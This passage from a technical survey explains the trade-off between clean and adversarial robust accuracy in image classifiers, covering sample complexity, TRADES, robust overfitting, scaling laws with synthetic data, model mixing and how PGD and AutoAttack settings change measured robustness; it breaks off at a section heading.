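For example, let d = 10,000 and σ = 5, and let every component of θ be +1 or −1. After a single training example, each component of w is the true value plus noise five times as large. The errors mostly cancel in the score, which for the first class averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so clean accuracy is above 99.9%.

An attacker who can change each component by 0.5 can lower the score by half the sum of the absolute values in w. Noise inflates that sum to about 40,700, so the attack lowers the score by about 20,300 and gives it the wrong sign for almost every input. If the learner averages ten examples, the noise shrinks and the sum drops to about 15,000. The attack then lowers the score by only about 7,500, and robust accuracy exceeds 99%.

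Schmidt and colleagues proved that in larger problems of this type, where σ grows in proportion to the fourth root of d, one example still suffices for high clean accuracy, but robust accuracy requires a number of examples that grows roughly as ε²√d. No learning algorithm can reduce that number by more than a logarithmic factor. With too few examples, the learner's best estimate of the centre is so close to zero that every component lies within the attacker's budget. The attacker can then subtract this estimate from inputs of one class and add it to inputs of the other, so that the learner cannot tell the classes apart and can only guess.

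The extra data requirement depends on the type of data. If every component is exactly +1 or −1, the classifier can round each one to the nearer value, which undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robust accuracy too. This may help explain why robustness is easier on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white. Adding a rounding step to the network greatly reduced the number of examples needed on MNIST but made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10.

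The experiments on real images agree with the theory. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified its training images almost perfectly even under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was only 47%. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy stopped improving after far fewer training images than robust accuracy did.

According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), robust learning can need arbitrarily more examples than ordinary learning, and in some cases no finite number is enough. The extra requirement can disappear if the classifier only has to withstand most perturbations rather than all. The impossible cases arise only when the learner must choose from a fixed class of classifiers. Bagging, which trains several classifiers on different samples of the data and combines their predictions by vote, can produce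 a classifier outside that class. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) proves that the number of examples bagging needs grows only in proportion to the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible the original class is.

### How correct extra data can raise clean error

A shortage of data explains low robust accuracy more easily than a loss of clean accuracy. In the problem Schmidt and colleagues studied, averaging more examples improves both. Adversarial training also adds altered pictures with correct labels. Raghunathan and colleagues used linear regression without noise to show how adding correct data can still make a model's predictions worse.

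Suppose the true rule is y = x₁ + 2x₃, and the learner sees one example, the input (0, 0, 1) with output 2. Many rules fit this example. The learner picks the one whose squared weights have the smallest sum, which is y = 2x₃. It gets the weight on x₁ wrong by 1 and the weights on x₂ and x₃ right.

Adding a second correct example, the input (1, 1, 0) with output 1, shows only that the weights on x₁ and x₂ add up to 1. The rule with the smallest weights splits the total equally, which gives y = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 2x₃. The weight on x₁ has improved, but the weight on x₂ was right before and is now wrong.

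The effect on clean error depends on how much each input varies in the test data. If x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated and have mean squares of 1 and 10, the first rule has a squared error of 1 × 1² = 1. The second has an error of 1 × 0.5² + 10 × 0.5² = 2.75, so adding a correct example has nearly tripled the clean error. When the true rule puts no weight on x₂, this example raises the clean error whenever the mean square of x₂ is more than three times that of x₁.

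The harm comes from a mismatch between the learner's preference for small weights and the way the inputs vary. It vanishes once there are enough examples to determine all the weights. Unlabelled inputs can help earlier, because they show which inputs vary most. Raghunathan and colleagues studied a method called robust self-training:

1. Train a standard model on the labelled data.
2. Use it to label a large set of unlabelled inputs.
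3. Adversarially train a new model on both sets.

In the example, this means fitting both labelled examples while staying as close as possible to the first rule's predictions on unlabelled inputs. Changing the weight on x₂ affects those predictions much more than changing the weight on x₁, so the learner puts most of their combined weight on x₁. The result is about y = 0.91x₁ + 0.09x₂ + 2x₃, with a squared error of 0.09. For noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that robust self-training never has a higher clean error than the standard model, and that its robust error equals its clean error.

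Real networks come only part of the way. Raghunathan and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 networks with and without 500,000 unlabelled training pictures, at a budget of 8/255 and with PGD as the attack. The second row repeats the figures for Mądry and colleagues' network:

| Training | Unlabelled pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | none | 87.3% | 45.8% |
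| Standard self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |

Without the extra pictures, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points. When the standard and adversarially trained networks both used the extra pictures, the gap was 4.6 points. Robust accuracy also rose by 12.7 points, so the smaller gap didn't come from weaker robustness.

### The distance between classes

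If a cat picture and a dog picture were so similar that the allowed changes could turn both into the same picture, no classifier could be robust on both. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked four datasets for such pairs by measuring the ℓ∞ distance between each picture and the nearest training picture from a different class. The table gives the smallest distances they found, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1.

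| Dataset | Between training pictures | From test to training pictures | Budget ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |

Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet classes into a few broad ones. The table leaves out three duplicate or very noisy SVHN images, and Restricted ImageNet had a handful of similar cases.

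Perturbations of size at most ε can make two images identical only if the images are at most 2ε apart. On CIFAR-10, 2ε is about 16/255, while the closest pair of images with different labels is about 54/255 apart. On MNIST, the closest such pair is more than 2ε apart even at the more usual budget of ε = 0.3.

Yang and colleagues proved that if any two possible inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier exists that labels every input correctly, even after an attacker moves it by less than r. This classifier assigns each input to the nearest class. The moved input is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so its label stays correct. They concluded that the trade-off results from current training methods and is not intrinsic to these datasets.

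This conclusion is stronger than the measurements support. The proof is about every input that could occur, but Yang and colleagues measured distances only between pictures in the datasets. They acknowledge this difference, and their conclusion about all possible inputs assumes that the datasets are representative.

A sample from the Tsipras model would pass the distance test much more easily than CIFAR-10, even though no classifier for this problem can be both very accurate and robust. In a sample of 50,000 inputs from the version above, the closest pair with different labels would typically be more than 4 apart, over thirty times the 0.12 gap that an attacker with a budget of 0.06 could close. The distances are this large because ℓ∞ distance is the largest difference in any single feature, and two inputs with thousands of features almost always differ a lot in at least one of them.

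The distance from a cat picture to the nearest dog picture in the dataset also doesn't determine where the correct answer changes between the two. If it changes within 8/255 of the cat, a robust classifier must get some altered pictures within that distance wrong, however far away the dog is. Finding out where it changes requires human judgements of the altered pictures.

Even if a perfect classifier exists, training may not find it. Building the classifier in the proof requires every possible member of each class. Real training uses only a sample of pictures, and a test cat may be far from every training dog but even farther from every training cat. The training method can also rule out robustness. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) cites a proof that networks remain vulnerable if their weights barely move from their starting values during training.

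### Shortcomings of training

Yang and colleagues tested several training methods and found that adversarial training made a CIFAR-10 classifier much smoother, with outputs that changed about 16 times more slowly in response to small changes in the picture. But the network classified 99.8% of clean training pictures correctly and only 83.5% of clean test pictures. Under attack, the figures were 93.5% and 43.5%. A network with standard training had a much smaller gap on clean pictures, scoring 100% on training pictures and 93.8% on test pictures.

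A gap between training and test accuracy could come from too little data or from a method that makes poor use of the data. To separate these, Yang and colleagues kept the data fixed and added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it memorises less. On SVHN, dropout raised the clean accuracy of a network trained with TRADES from 91.9% to 94.1%, and its accuracy under PGD attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. Dropout also raised clean accuracy under standard training, but by less, so the shortfall of TRADES relative to standard training narrowed from 4.0 to 2.6 points. On CIFAR-10 the gains were smaller, and robust accuracy fell slightly for plain adversarial training.

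In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified CIFAR-10 training pictures whose predicted class an attack could change with only a tenth of the usual perturbation budget. Reducing the perturbations on these pictures during training barely changed final robust accuracy, and a suitable reduction improved clean accuracy. When they reduced the perturbations on the other pictures instead, robust accuracy fell sharply. At least part of the usual loss in clean accuracy therefore brings no gain in robustness. They argue that full-strength attacks on pictures near the boundary between classes complicate the boundary without helping the network learn anything that carries over to new pictures.

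### Predictions and results

The explanations make different predictions about what should happen to the accuracy cost:

| Change | Conflict in the data | Too little data | Poor training methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training data | Cost stays above zero | Cost shrinks towards zero | Cost shrinks only partly |
| Larger network | No effect once the network is large enough | Little effect without more data | Cost shrinks if the old network was too simple |
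| Larger budget | Cost rises | Cost rises | Cost rises |

Varying the budget is the least useful test because all three explanations predict that a larger budget will lower clean accuracy more. Tsipras and colleagues found this pattern. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points at a budget of 2/255, 5.7 points at 4/255 and 12.6 points at 8/255. On MNIST, the drop was 1.9 points at 0.3, and there was none at 0.1. Mixing unaltered pictures into each batch reduced the CIFAR-10 drop at 8/255 to 7.5 points but also lowered robust accuracy from 41.9% to 37.6%, so clean accuracy doesn't fall only because the network never sees clean pictures.

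The effect of robust training on clean accuracy depends on the type of perturbation as well as its size. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks against rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts, clean accuracy rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%. Any conflict between robustness and clean accuracy would therefore have to be specific to certain kinds of perturbation, such as small changes to every pixel.

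Network size clearly matters in at least some cases. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) discusses Preetum Nakkiran's earlier proposal that robust classifiers need to be more complex than ordinary ones. If so, a network can be large enough for clean accuracy but too small for robustness. Yang and colleagues' MNIST results fit this proposal. With a strong setting of TRADES, a small network lost 1.7 points of clean accuracy compared with standard training, while a larger one lost none. Size can't be the whole explanation on CIFAR-10, where networks are already large enough to fit the training pictures almost perfectly under attack.

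As the training set grows, the drop in clean accuracy from adversarial training may first rise and then fall, which would reconcile two findings. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when the training set was very small, especially on MNIST, and reduced it once the set was larger. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the drop on CIFAR-10 shrank as they added labelled images. They cite a theoretical analysis by Min and colleagues that predicts this rise and fall for weak attackers, with the drop vanishing as the data grows without limit. For attackers strong enough to change the true class, the same analysis predicts a drop that remains however much data is added.

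Later results mostly favour the explanations based on data and training. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in VanillaBench trails standard-trained networks of the same family by only 1.2 to 2.4 points in clean accuracy, though it had synthetic training images that they lacked. Bunzel finds that recent robust models are closer to standard-trained ones than early models were, but that the gap is still substantial on harder datasets, especially CIFAR-100. A shortage of data could explain this, since CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class and CIFAR-10 has 5,000. A conflict between accuracy and robustness could also explain it, since telling similar classes apart may depend more on fragile features. Much of the accuracy loss measured so far was avoidable, but these results don't rule out a smaller permanent loss at the usual perturbation budgets.

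## Choosing the balance between clean and robust accuracy in training

Training models with one method at several settings and plotting each model's clean accuracy against its robust accuracy gives a curve. Changing the training budget or the TRADES coefficient β moves a model along this curve, raising one kind of accuracy and lowering the other. More training data can shift the whole curve, so that a model gains one without losing the other. Many papers claim such a shift, but to support the claim, a new model has to beat the baseline's whole curve, because beating a single point may only mean that the baseline had a different setting.

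### The training budget

The simplest control is ε, the largest perturbation used in training. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 at five budgets and ran AutoAttack on each version at every budget:

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust at 1/255 | Robust at 2/255 | Robust at 4/255 | Robust at 8/255 |
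|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 95.1% | 27.8% | 2.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 1/255 | 93.1% | 83.7% | 71.3% | 41.1% | 7.1% |
| 2/255 | 91.1% | 82.9% | 75.0% | 51.7% | 18.0% |
| 4/255 | 88.5% | 80.6% | 74.2% | 56.1% | 26.8% |
| 8/255 | 84.1% | 74.3% | 68.1% | 57.0% | 31.3% |

Adversarial training with a budget of only 1/255 lowers clean accuracy by two points and raises accuracy against attacks of that size by 56 points. Raising the training budget from 4/255 to 8/255 lowers clean accuracy by another 4.4 points. It also raises accuracy against the strongest attack by 4.5 points but lowers accuracy against a 1/255 attack by 6.3 points. Training against large perturbations is therefore a poor precaution for someone who expects only small ones.

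The pattern in this table is more reliable than the absolute scores. Wang and colleagues trained the same type of network with ordinary PGD, and it scored 46.7% under AutoAttack at 8/255, far above the 31.3% here. One likely reason for the gap is that Hou and Liu trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training set) and mention no early stopping.

### TRADES

TRADES keeps ε fixed and changes the loss instead. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived it by splitting robust error, the share of pictures on which some allowed change produces a wrong answer. (This is a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who trained provably robust networks.) If a picture counts as a robust error, either the model misclassifies it with no change at all, or the model classifies it correctly until an attacker changes it. No picture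 can do both, so

$$\text{robust error} = \text{clean error} + \text{boundary error}$$

where the boundary error is the share of pictures that the model gets right only until an attacker changes them. For example, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network has 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under twenty steps of PGD. Its clean error is 12.7%, and its boundary error is at least 41.5%.

Neither error can be minimised directly, because each counts right and wrong answers and so gives no useful gradient. TRADES replaces the clean error with the usual cross-entropy loss on the clean picture. It replaces the boundary error with the largest difference an attacker can create between the network's outputs on the clean and altered pictures:

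$$\min_\theta\;\underset{(x,y)}{\text{average}}\left[L(f_\theta(x),y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\right]$$

Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the list of class probabilities for picture x. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_k p_k\log(p_k/q_k)$. It is zero when the probability lists p and q are equal and grows as they become more different. The original paper writes 1/λ for β.

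To see what β does, consider two networks that classify the same picture into one of two classes. Both give the correct class a probability of 0.60 under attack, but they differ on the clean picture:

| Network | Clean probability | Attacked probability | Loss in plain adversarial training | TRADES loss, β = 1 | TRADES loss, β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 1.46 |
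| B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.49 |

Plain adversarial training uses only the attacked picture to compute the loss, so both networks have the same loss. Under TRADES with β = 1, A has the lower loss because it is more confident on the clean picture. With β = 6, B has the lower loss because its output barely changes between the two pictures. If β were extremely large, the network with the lowest loss would be one that gives every picture the same probabilities, which would make it perfectly stable but useless as a classifier.

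Zhang and colleagues use PGD for the inner maximum, but start it from a tiny random perturbation of the clean picture. At the clean picture itself, the divergence and its gradient are both zero, so PGD would have no direction to follow.

They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 at ten values of β, with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), and tested each version with twenty steps of PGD. These are seven of the ten:

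| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust points gained per clean point lost since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% | 6.4 |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 82.9% | 50.3% | 0.6 |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 0.3 |

As β rises, each point of clean accuracy lost brings a steadily smaller gain in robust accuracy. The gain is at least two points up to β = 2, but only a third of a point between 4 and 5. The best setting depends on the network and the data. On a much larger network, raising β from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 88.6% to 84.9% and raised robust accuracy from 49.1% to 56.6%, a gain of about two points for each point lost. On MNIST, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

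This table can also test a claimed improvement. Suppose a new method reached 86.0% clean and 46.7% robust accuracy on the same network under the same attack. Its clean accuracy would be 4.3 points higher than that of TRADES at β = 5, and its robust accuracy 3.9 points lower. This result lies almost exactly on the line between β = 1 and β = 2, so TRADES could match it with a lower β. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) examines a separate problem, that some TRADES runs appear more robust than they are.

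### When to stop training

Adversarially trained networks often get worse on test pictures as training continues, whereas ordinary networks usually keep improving or at least do not get worse. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and measured robust accuracy on the test set throughout. It peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, and fell to 48.6% by the end of training, although robust accuracy on the training pictures was still rising.

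Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. Robust accuracy fell from a peak of 28.1% to 21.4% by the end of training on CIFAR-100, and from 37.3% to 14.5% on ImageNet. Larger networks also overfitted, though they reached higher peaks. Smoother learning-rate schedules did not prevent the overfitting.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the best point in training. Choosing that point with the test set would inflate the score, so Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training pictures and attacked those instead. The version of the 18-layer network chosen this way had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, only 0.2 points below the best version available. Penalties on large weights and two common ways of altering the training pictures did no better than early stopping alone.

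Most of TRADES's apparent gain in robust accuracy came from early stopping. Zhang and colleagues reported 56.6% robust accuracy for TRADES and 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' network, but Rice and colleagues found that TRADES fell to 49.4% if training ran to the end. When they stopped plain PGD training early as well, it reached 57.7% under a twenty-step attack like the one in the TRADES paper. TRADES is still useful for setting the balance between clean and robust accuracy, but so is the training budget, ε. Hou and Liu cite earlier work in which changing ε alone gave comparable trade-offs.

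Weight averaging is another common remedy. The trainer keeps a second copy of the weights and, after each update, moves it slightly towards the current ones:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \tau\,\bar\theta+(1-\tau)\,\theta$$

With τ = 0.999, the copy averages the weights over roughly the last thousand updates, which smooths out fluctuations between them. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, plain PGD training with weight averaging reached 83.5% clean accuracy and 49.9% under AutoAttack. Their own PGD training without averaging reached 82.9% and 46.7% on a slightly different 18-layer network, so averaging probably improves robustness without lowering clean accuracy. Averaging adds almost no computing time, and a baseline that omits it is out of date.

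### Unlabelled and synthetic pictures

More data shifts the curve further than either remedy. Rice and colleagues used 500,000 unlabelled pictures with robust self-training, the method from the previous section that Carmon and colleagues proposed in 2019. Together with early stopping, it raised the best robust accuracy of their 18-layer network under ten steps of PGD from 53.3% to 59.8%. It was the only addition they tested that clearly beat early stopping alone. But robust accuracy varied a lot between epochs and averaged only 52.9% over the last five, so the choice of checkpoint still mattered.

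TRADES suits unlabelled pictures because its divergence term needs no label. In Raghunathan and colleagues' version, this term compares the robust network's output on an attacked unlabelled picture with a standard-trained classifier's output on the clean one. Minimising the term therefore brings the robust network's outputs closer to an accurate model's, as well as making them more stable under attack.

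Real pictures that resemble the training set are limited, but a generative model can make as many as needed. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) used a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture over many small steps. The best checkpoint came around epoch 87 of 400 without generated pictures, but at the end of training with 20 million of them. The generated pictures also largely eliminated robust overfitting, though short training runs were now too short for the network to learn enough from the larger set. The paper's best model scored 70.69% under AutoAttack.

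### Scaling laws

To find out how far more data and larger networks can help, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 pictures and fitted a formula to the results. They also varied the quality of the pictures, measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is zero when they match. Their generators' FIDs ranged from 35.5, which is poor, to 1.65.

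With N for the number of weights and D for the number of training pictures, their formula is equivalent to

$$\text{loss}=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{r}}{D^{b}}+E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{s}$$

The other letters are constants fitted to the training runs. The loss is the TRADES loss with β = 5, measured on test pictures attacked with forty steps of PGD. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the middle term shrinks as the dataset grows. The last term depends only on picture quality, so it sets a minimum loss that a larger network or dataset cannot lower.

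The estimated floor is 0.56 for pictures with an FID of 1.76 and 0.48 for perfect pictures. With perfect pictures, a training run of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations would reach 0.53, which is already below the first floor. So with enough computing power, better pictures help more than additional pictures of the same quality. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the main constants to 40 runs on their best dataset and the two quality exponents to three other datasets. The formula predicted the losses on two further datasets well, but it fitted poorly when they included the worst pictures.

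The formula can also be used to divide a fixed amount of computing power between network size (N) and dataset size (D), since training takes about 7,822 × N × D operations. The best network size grows as the total computing power raised to the power 0.48, and the best dataset size as the total raised to the power 0.52. Ten times as much computing power should therefore go into a network about three times as large and a dataset slightly more than three times as large. By this measure, the earlier record model was too big for its data. A network with 79 million weights, compared with the record model's 267 million, reached 71.59% robust accuracy with the same amount of training computation, 0.9 points higher than the record. Using half the ideal number of weights adds only about 10% to the training computation, which is often worthwhile because the smaller network takes less computation to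 run.

Their largest network reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Both figures are far above anything on the TRADES curve for the small network, so these gains shifted the curve. Progress since then has been slow. The MeanSparse version of this network still led VanillaBench's CIFAR-10 models in 2026, with 75.28% robust accuracy.

The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, about what Bartoldson and colleagues estimate people would score on attacked pictures. Reaching human performance would take around 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of 2024. Their largest network took a little over 10²¹ operations, so the estimate extends the trend by a factor of almost a billion, and small errors in the fitted constants could change the result enormously. The estimate also assumes the same kind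 of network and training method, so it is better evidence that scaling up this approach is impractical than that 90% is a limit for every method.

### Combining two models

Another approach leaves training alone and combines a standard-trained model with a robust one. The simplest version averages their class probabilities, giving weight w to the robust model:

$$p_{\text{mix}}=(1-w)\,p_{\text{standard}}+w\,p_{\text{robust}}$$

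In the worst case, an attack makes the standard-trained model give a wrong class a probability of 1. The mixture is still right if the robust model gives the correct class a probability more than (1 − w)/w higher than any other class, which is a lead of 0.25 when w = 0.8. On a clean picture, the standard-trained model usually gives the correct class a probability near 1, so with the same w it can correct a mistake by the robust model if the robust model's lead for the wrong class is below about 0.25.

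Mixing therefore works well if the robust model has a large confidence margin when it is right under attack and a small one when it is wrong on clean images. MixedNUTS (2024) increases this difference by reshaping the robust model's logits before mixing, without retraining either model. Many robust models are underconfident, so without such a step their margins are often too small to protect the mixture.

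Combining models without this care gains little. Hou and Liu tested an ensemble with five times as many weights as a single network, which reached 94.5% clean accuracy and 20.1% robust accuracy at 8/255 under twenty steps of PGD. A single network trained at 1/255 reached 93.1% clean and 20.5% robust accuracy, and beat the ensemble by about three points against attacks of 2/255. MoRE, a more elaborate mixture of robust networks, reached 84.5% clean and 41.2% robust accuracy, close to the 84.1% and 43.1% of one network trained at 8/255.

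### Recent claims to improve the trade-off

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 claim higher accuracy on both measures, or good accuracy at several budgets at once:

- SIP-AT, by Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, leaves the most important pixels of each training picture unperturbed. The attacker in the test may still change every pixel.
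- RAAT, by Wang and colleagues, adds a second change to the weaker perturbations near class boundaries described earlier. It blends two attacked versions of a picture and trains the network to give the blend a matching mixture of predictions.
- SAFT, by Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, starts from a pretrained network and updates only the roughly 5% of weights with the largest gradients under attack.
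- TCN, by Hou and Liu, is a single network that takes the expected perturbation budget as an extra input and adjusts its internal values accordingly.

All the results below are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under AutoAttack. Each pair gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy.

| Method | Network | Baseline | Baseline result | New result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIP-AT | WideResNet-34 | Plain adversarial training | 83.9% / 45.5% | 86.1% / 36.5% |
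| SIP-AT | ResNet-18 | Plain adversarial training | 74.4% / 28.4% | 82.3% / 35.1% |
| RAAT | PreActResNet-18 | ReBAT, a strong earlier method | 82.1% / 50.7% | 82.8% / 51.7% |
| SAFT | ViT-B, a transformer | Updating all weights | 85.0% / 41.2% | 82.6% / 41.6% |
| TCN, set to 8/255 | ResNet-18 | Plain adversarial training | 84.1% / 31.3% | 87.4% / 25.3% |

On the larger network, SIP-AT gains 2.2 points of clean accuracy and loses nine points of robust accuracy, much as training with a smaller perturbation budget would. It is slightly more robust than the baseline at 1/255 and less robust at 4/255, which fits that explanation. On the smaller network, it seems to improve both accuracies by about seven points, but the baseline is weak. Wang and colleagues used plain PGD training on the same architecture and got 82.9% clean and 46.7% robust accuracy, both higher than SIP-AT's.

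RAAT has the best evidence of a real shift, because Wang and colleagues built it on ReBAT's code and kept the architecture the same. Its improvement over ReBAT is less than one point on each measure. Compared with plain training with weight averaging, RAAT gains 1.8 points of robust accuracy but loses 0.7 points of clean accuracy, so its advantage over the simplest good baseline is less clear.

SAFT mainly saves memory. Peak use fell from 6.6 to 5.6 gigabytes, but training took just as long because SAFT still calculates every gradient. Compared with updating all weights, SAFT loses 2.5 points of clean accuracy and gains 0.5 points of robust accuracy. Combined with TRADES, it gains 0.8 clean points and loses 0.3 robust points. It has higher clean and robust accuracy than adapter methods, which train small added modules. The SAFT paper acknowledges that the trade-off remains.

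TCN's 93.9% clean accuracy and 45.2% robust accuracy come from different settings of the same network. The clean figure uses the setting for unattacked images, at which robust accuracy at 8/255 is only 11.7%. Someone who does not know whether an image has been altered has to pick one setting for both cases. The 45.2% was also measured with twenty steps of PGD, and AutoAttack lowers it to 25.3%, below the matched baseline. On a larger network the gap is wider, with TCN at 24.5% and the baseline at 37.5%. Hou and Liu write that TCN matches or beats the best baseline under all three of their attacks, but their AutoAttack results contradict this at 2/255 and above.

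Another group of methods tries to reduce the compute that adversarial training needs. Training on single-step attacks is fast, but it can collapse within one epoch, with accuracy under PGD falling to almost zero while accuracy under the single-step attack rises. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by adjusting the step size to how sharply the loss surface curves. On PathMNIST, a set of small medical images, it reached 84.9% clean accuracy and 35.5% under AutoAttack, while two earlier single-step methods had less than 2% robust accuracy. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it beat the better of the two by 9.0 percentage points in clean accuracy and 1.4 in robust accuracy. Each method kept the same settings across datasets. When the team tuned the earlier methods for PathMNIST, it found either no settings that worked or settings that did much worse on other datasets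 such as CIFAR-10. SORA is a clear improvement for single-step training, but Teymourian and colleagues treat multi-step training as the upper limit, so they do not claim to improve the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy for someone with enough compute to train with ten steps.

### Choosing a model from the cost of errors

A point on the curve is better or worse only for a particular use. Suppose an attacker alters a share q of the inputs, an error on a clean input costs 1, and an error on an attacked input costs C. The average cost per input is

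$$(1-q)(1-\text{clean accuracy})+q\,C\,(1-\text{robust accuracy})$$

A more robust model is worth choosing if qC times its gain in robust accuracy exceeds (1 − q) times its loss in clean accuracy. The table gives the expected cost per 1,000 inputs for some of the TRADES models above and for Hou and Liu's standard-trained network of a similar design.

| Model | 1 in 1,000 attacked, C = 100 | 1 in 100 attacked, C = 20 | 1 in 100 attacked, C = 100 |
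|---|---|---|---|
| Standard-trained | **149** | 249 | 1,049 |
| TRADES, β = 0.2 | 167 | **228** | 726 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 185 | 239 | 682 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 212 | 261 | **663** |
| TRADES, β = 5 | 232 | 280 | 675 |

If attacks are rare, the standard-trained model has the lowest cost even though every attack on it succeeds, because the robust models make many more errors on ordinary inputs. If attacks are ten times as common, β = 3 is best, though the costs for β = 2 and β = 4 are almost the same. The exact value of β therefore matters less than a realistic estimate of q and C. Estimating q is hard because it can depend on the model, since attackers will probably attack a system more if they find it easy to fool. The robust accuracies are upper bounds, so the TRADES models' true costs would be somewhat higher than the table shows.

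Improving the trade-off curve between clean and robust accuracy reduces the expected cost much more than choosing the best point on an existing curve. With one input in 100 attacked and C = 100, Bartoldson and colleagues' best network would have an expected cost of about 326, half that of the best TRADES model in the table. With one in 1,000 attacked, its expected cost would be 89. At that rate, the most accurate standard-trained model in VanillaBench, with 99.5% clean accuracy, would have an expected cost of 105 if every attack on it succeeded.

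## Running a standard set of attacks, and how the choice changes the score

Replacing 20-step PGD with AutoAttack lowered the measured robust accuracy of Hou and Liu's TCN by 19.9 points. PGD leaves several settings to the evaluator, and a poor choice can make a weak model look robust. AutoAttack fixes the settings in advance and combines attacks that fail in different ways.

### The settings of PGD

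Papers usually give the number of steps, as in "PGD-20", but this means little without the step size. Ten steps, each a hundredth of the budget, can change a pixel value by at most a tenth of the budget, so most of the allowed images stay out of reach. Very large steps can reach the whole range but may jump past the worst points. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps at seven step sizes and found that the loss stopped rising after a few steps, except with extremely small steps, which kept raising it for longer but did no better in the end.

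Restarts repeat the attack from new random starting points. A picture counts as correctly classified only if every run fails, so an extra restart can lower the score but never raise it.

PGD usually maximizes the cross-entropy loss, but it can instead maximize the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), which compares the logits directly. Croce and Hein tried both losses at three step sizes, always with 100 steps and five restarts. The table shows the accuracy that two CIFAR-10 networks kept under these attacks at a budget ε of 8/255. One is by Mądry and colleagues, and the other is a 2019 network by Wang and Zhang.

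| Loss | Step size | Mądry and colleagues | Wang and Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | ε/10 | 44.9% | 69.6% |
| Cross-entropy | ε/4 | 44.8% | 69.1% |
| Cross-entropy | 2ε | 46.5% | 61.0% |
| DLR | ε/10 | 46.5% | 54.8% |
| DLR | ε/4 | 46.3% | 49.0% |
| DLR | 2ε | 48.1% | 35.2% |

The choice of settings changes the first score by 3.3 points and the second by 34.5. The last row's settings give the strongest attack on Wang and Zhang's network and the weakest on Mądry and colleagues', so an evaluator cannot tune PGD on one model and reuse the settings on another. Croce and Hein suggest that networks like Wang and Zhang's have misleading gradients, known as gradient masking. If so, PGD with huge steps works better because it behaves more like a random search.

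The last setting is whether the attack is targeted. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class and usually pushes the input towards the closest one. It can fail to reach that class even when another is within reach. A targeted attack pushes towards one chosen class, and the evaluator repeats it for several classes and counts any misclassification as a success. With the DLR loss, targeting lowered the score of Mądry and colleagues' network from 46.0% to 44.3%, and that of a network by Zhang and Wang from 49.0% to 37.3%. Part of these drops may come from a longer search, since the targeted attack tried nine classes while the untargeted one had five restarts. On MNIST, the untargeted attack usually did better.

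### How rescaled logits defeat cross-entropy

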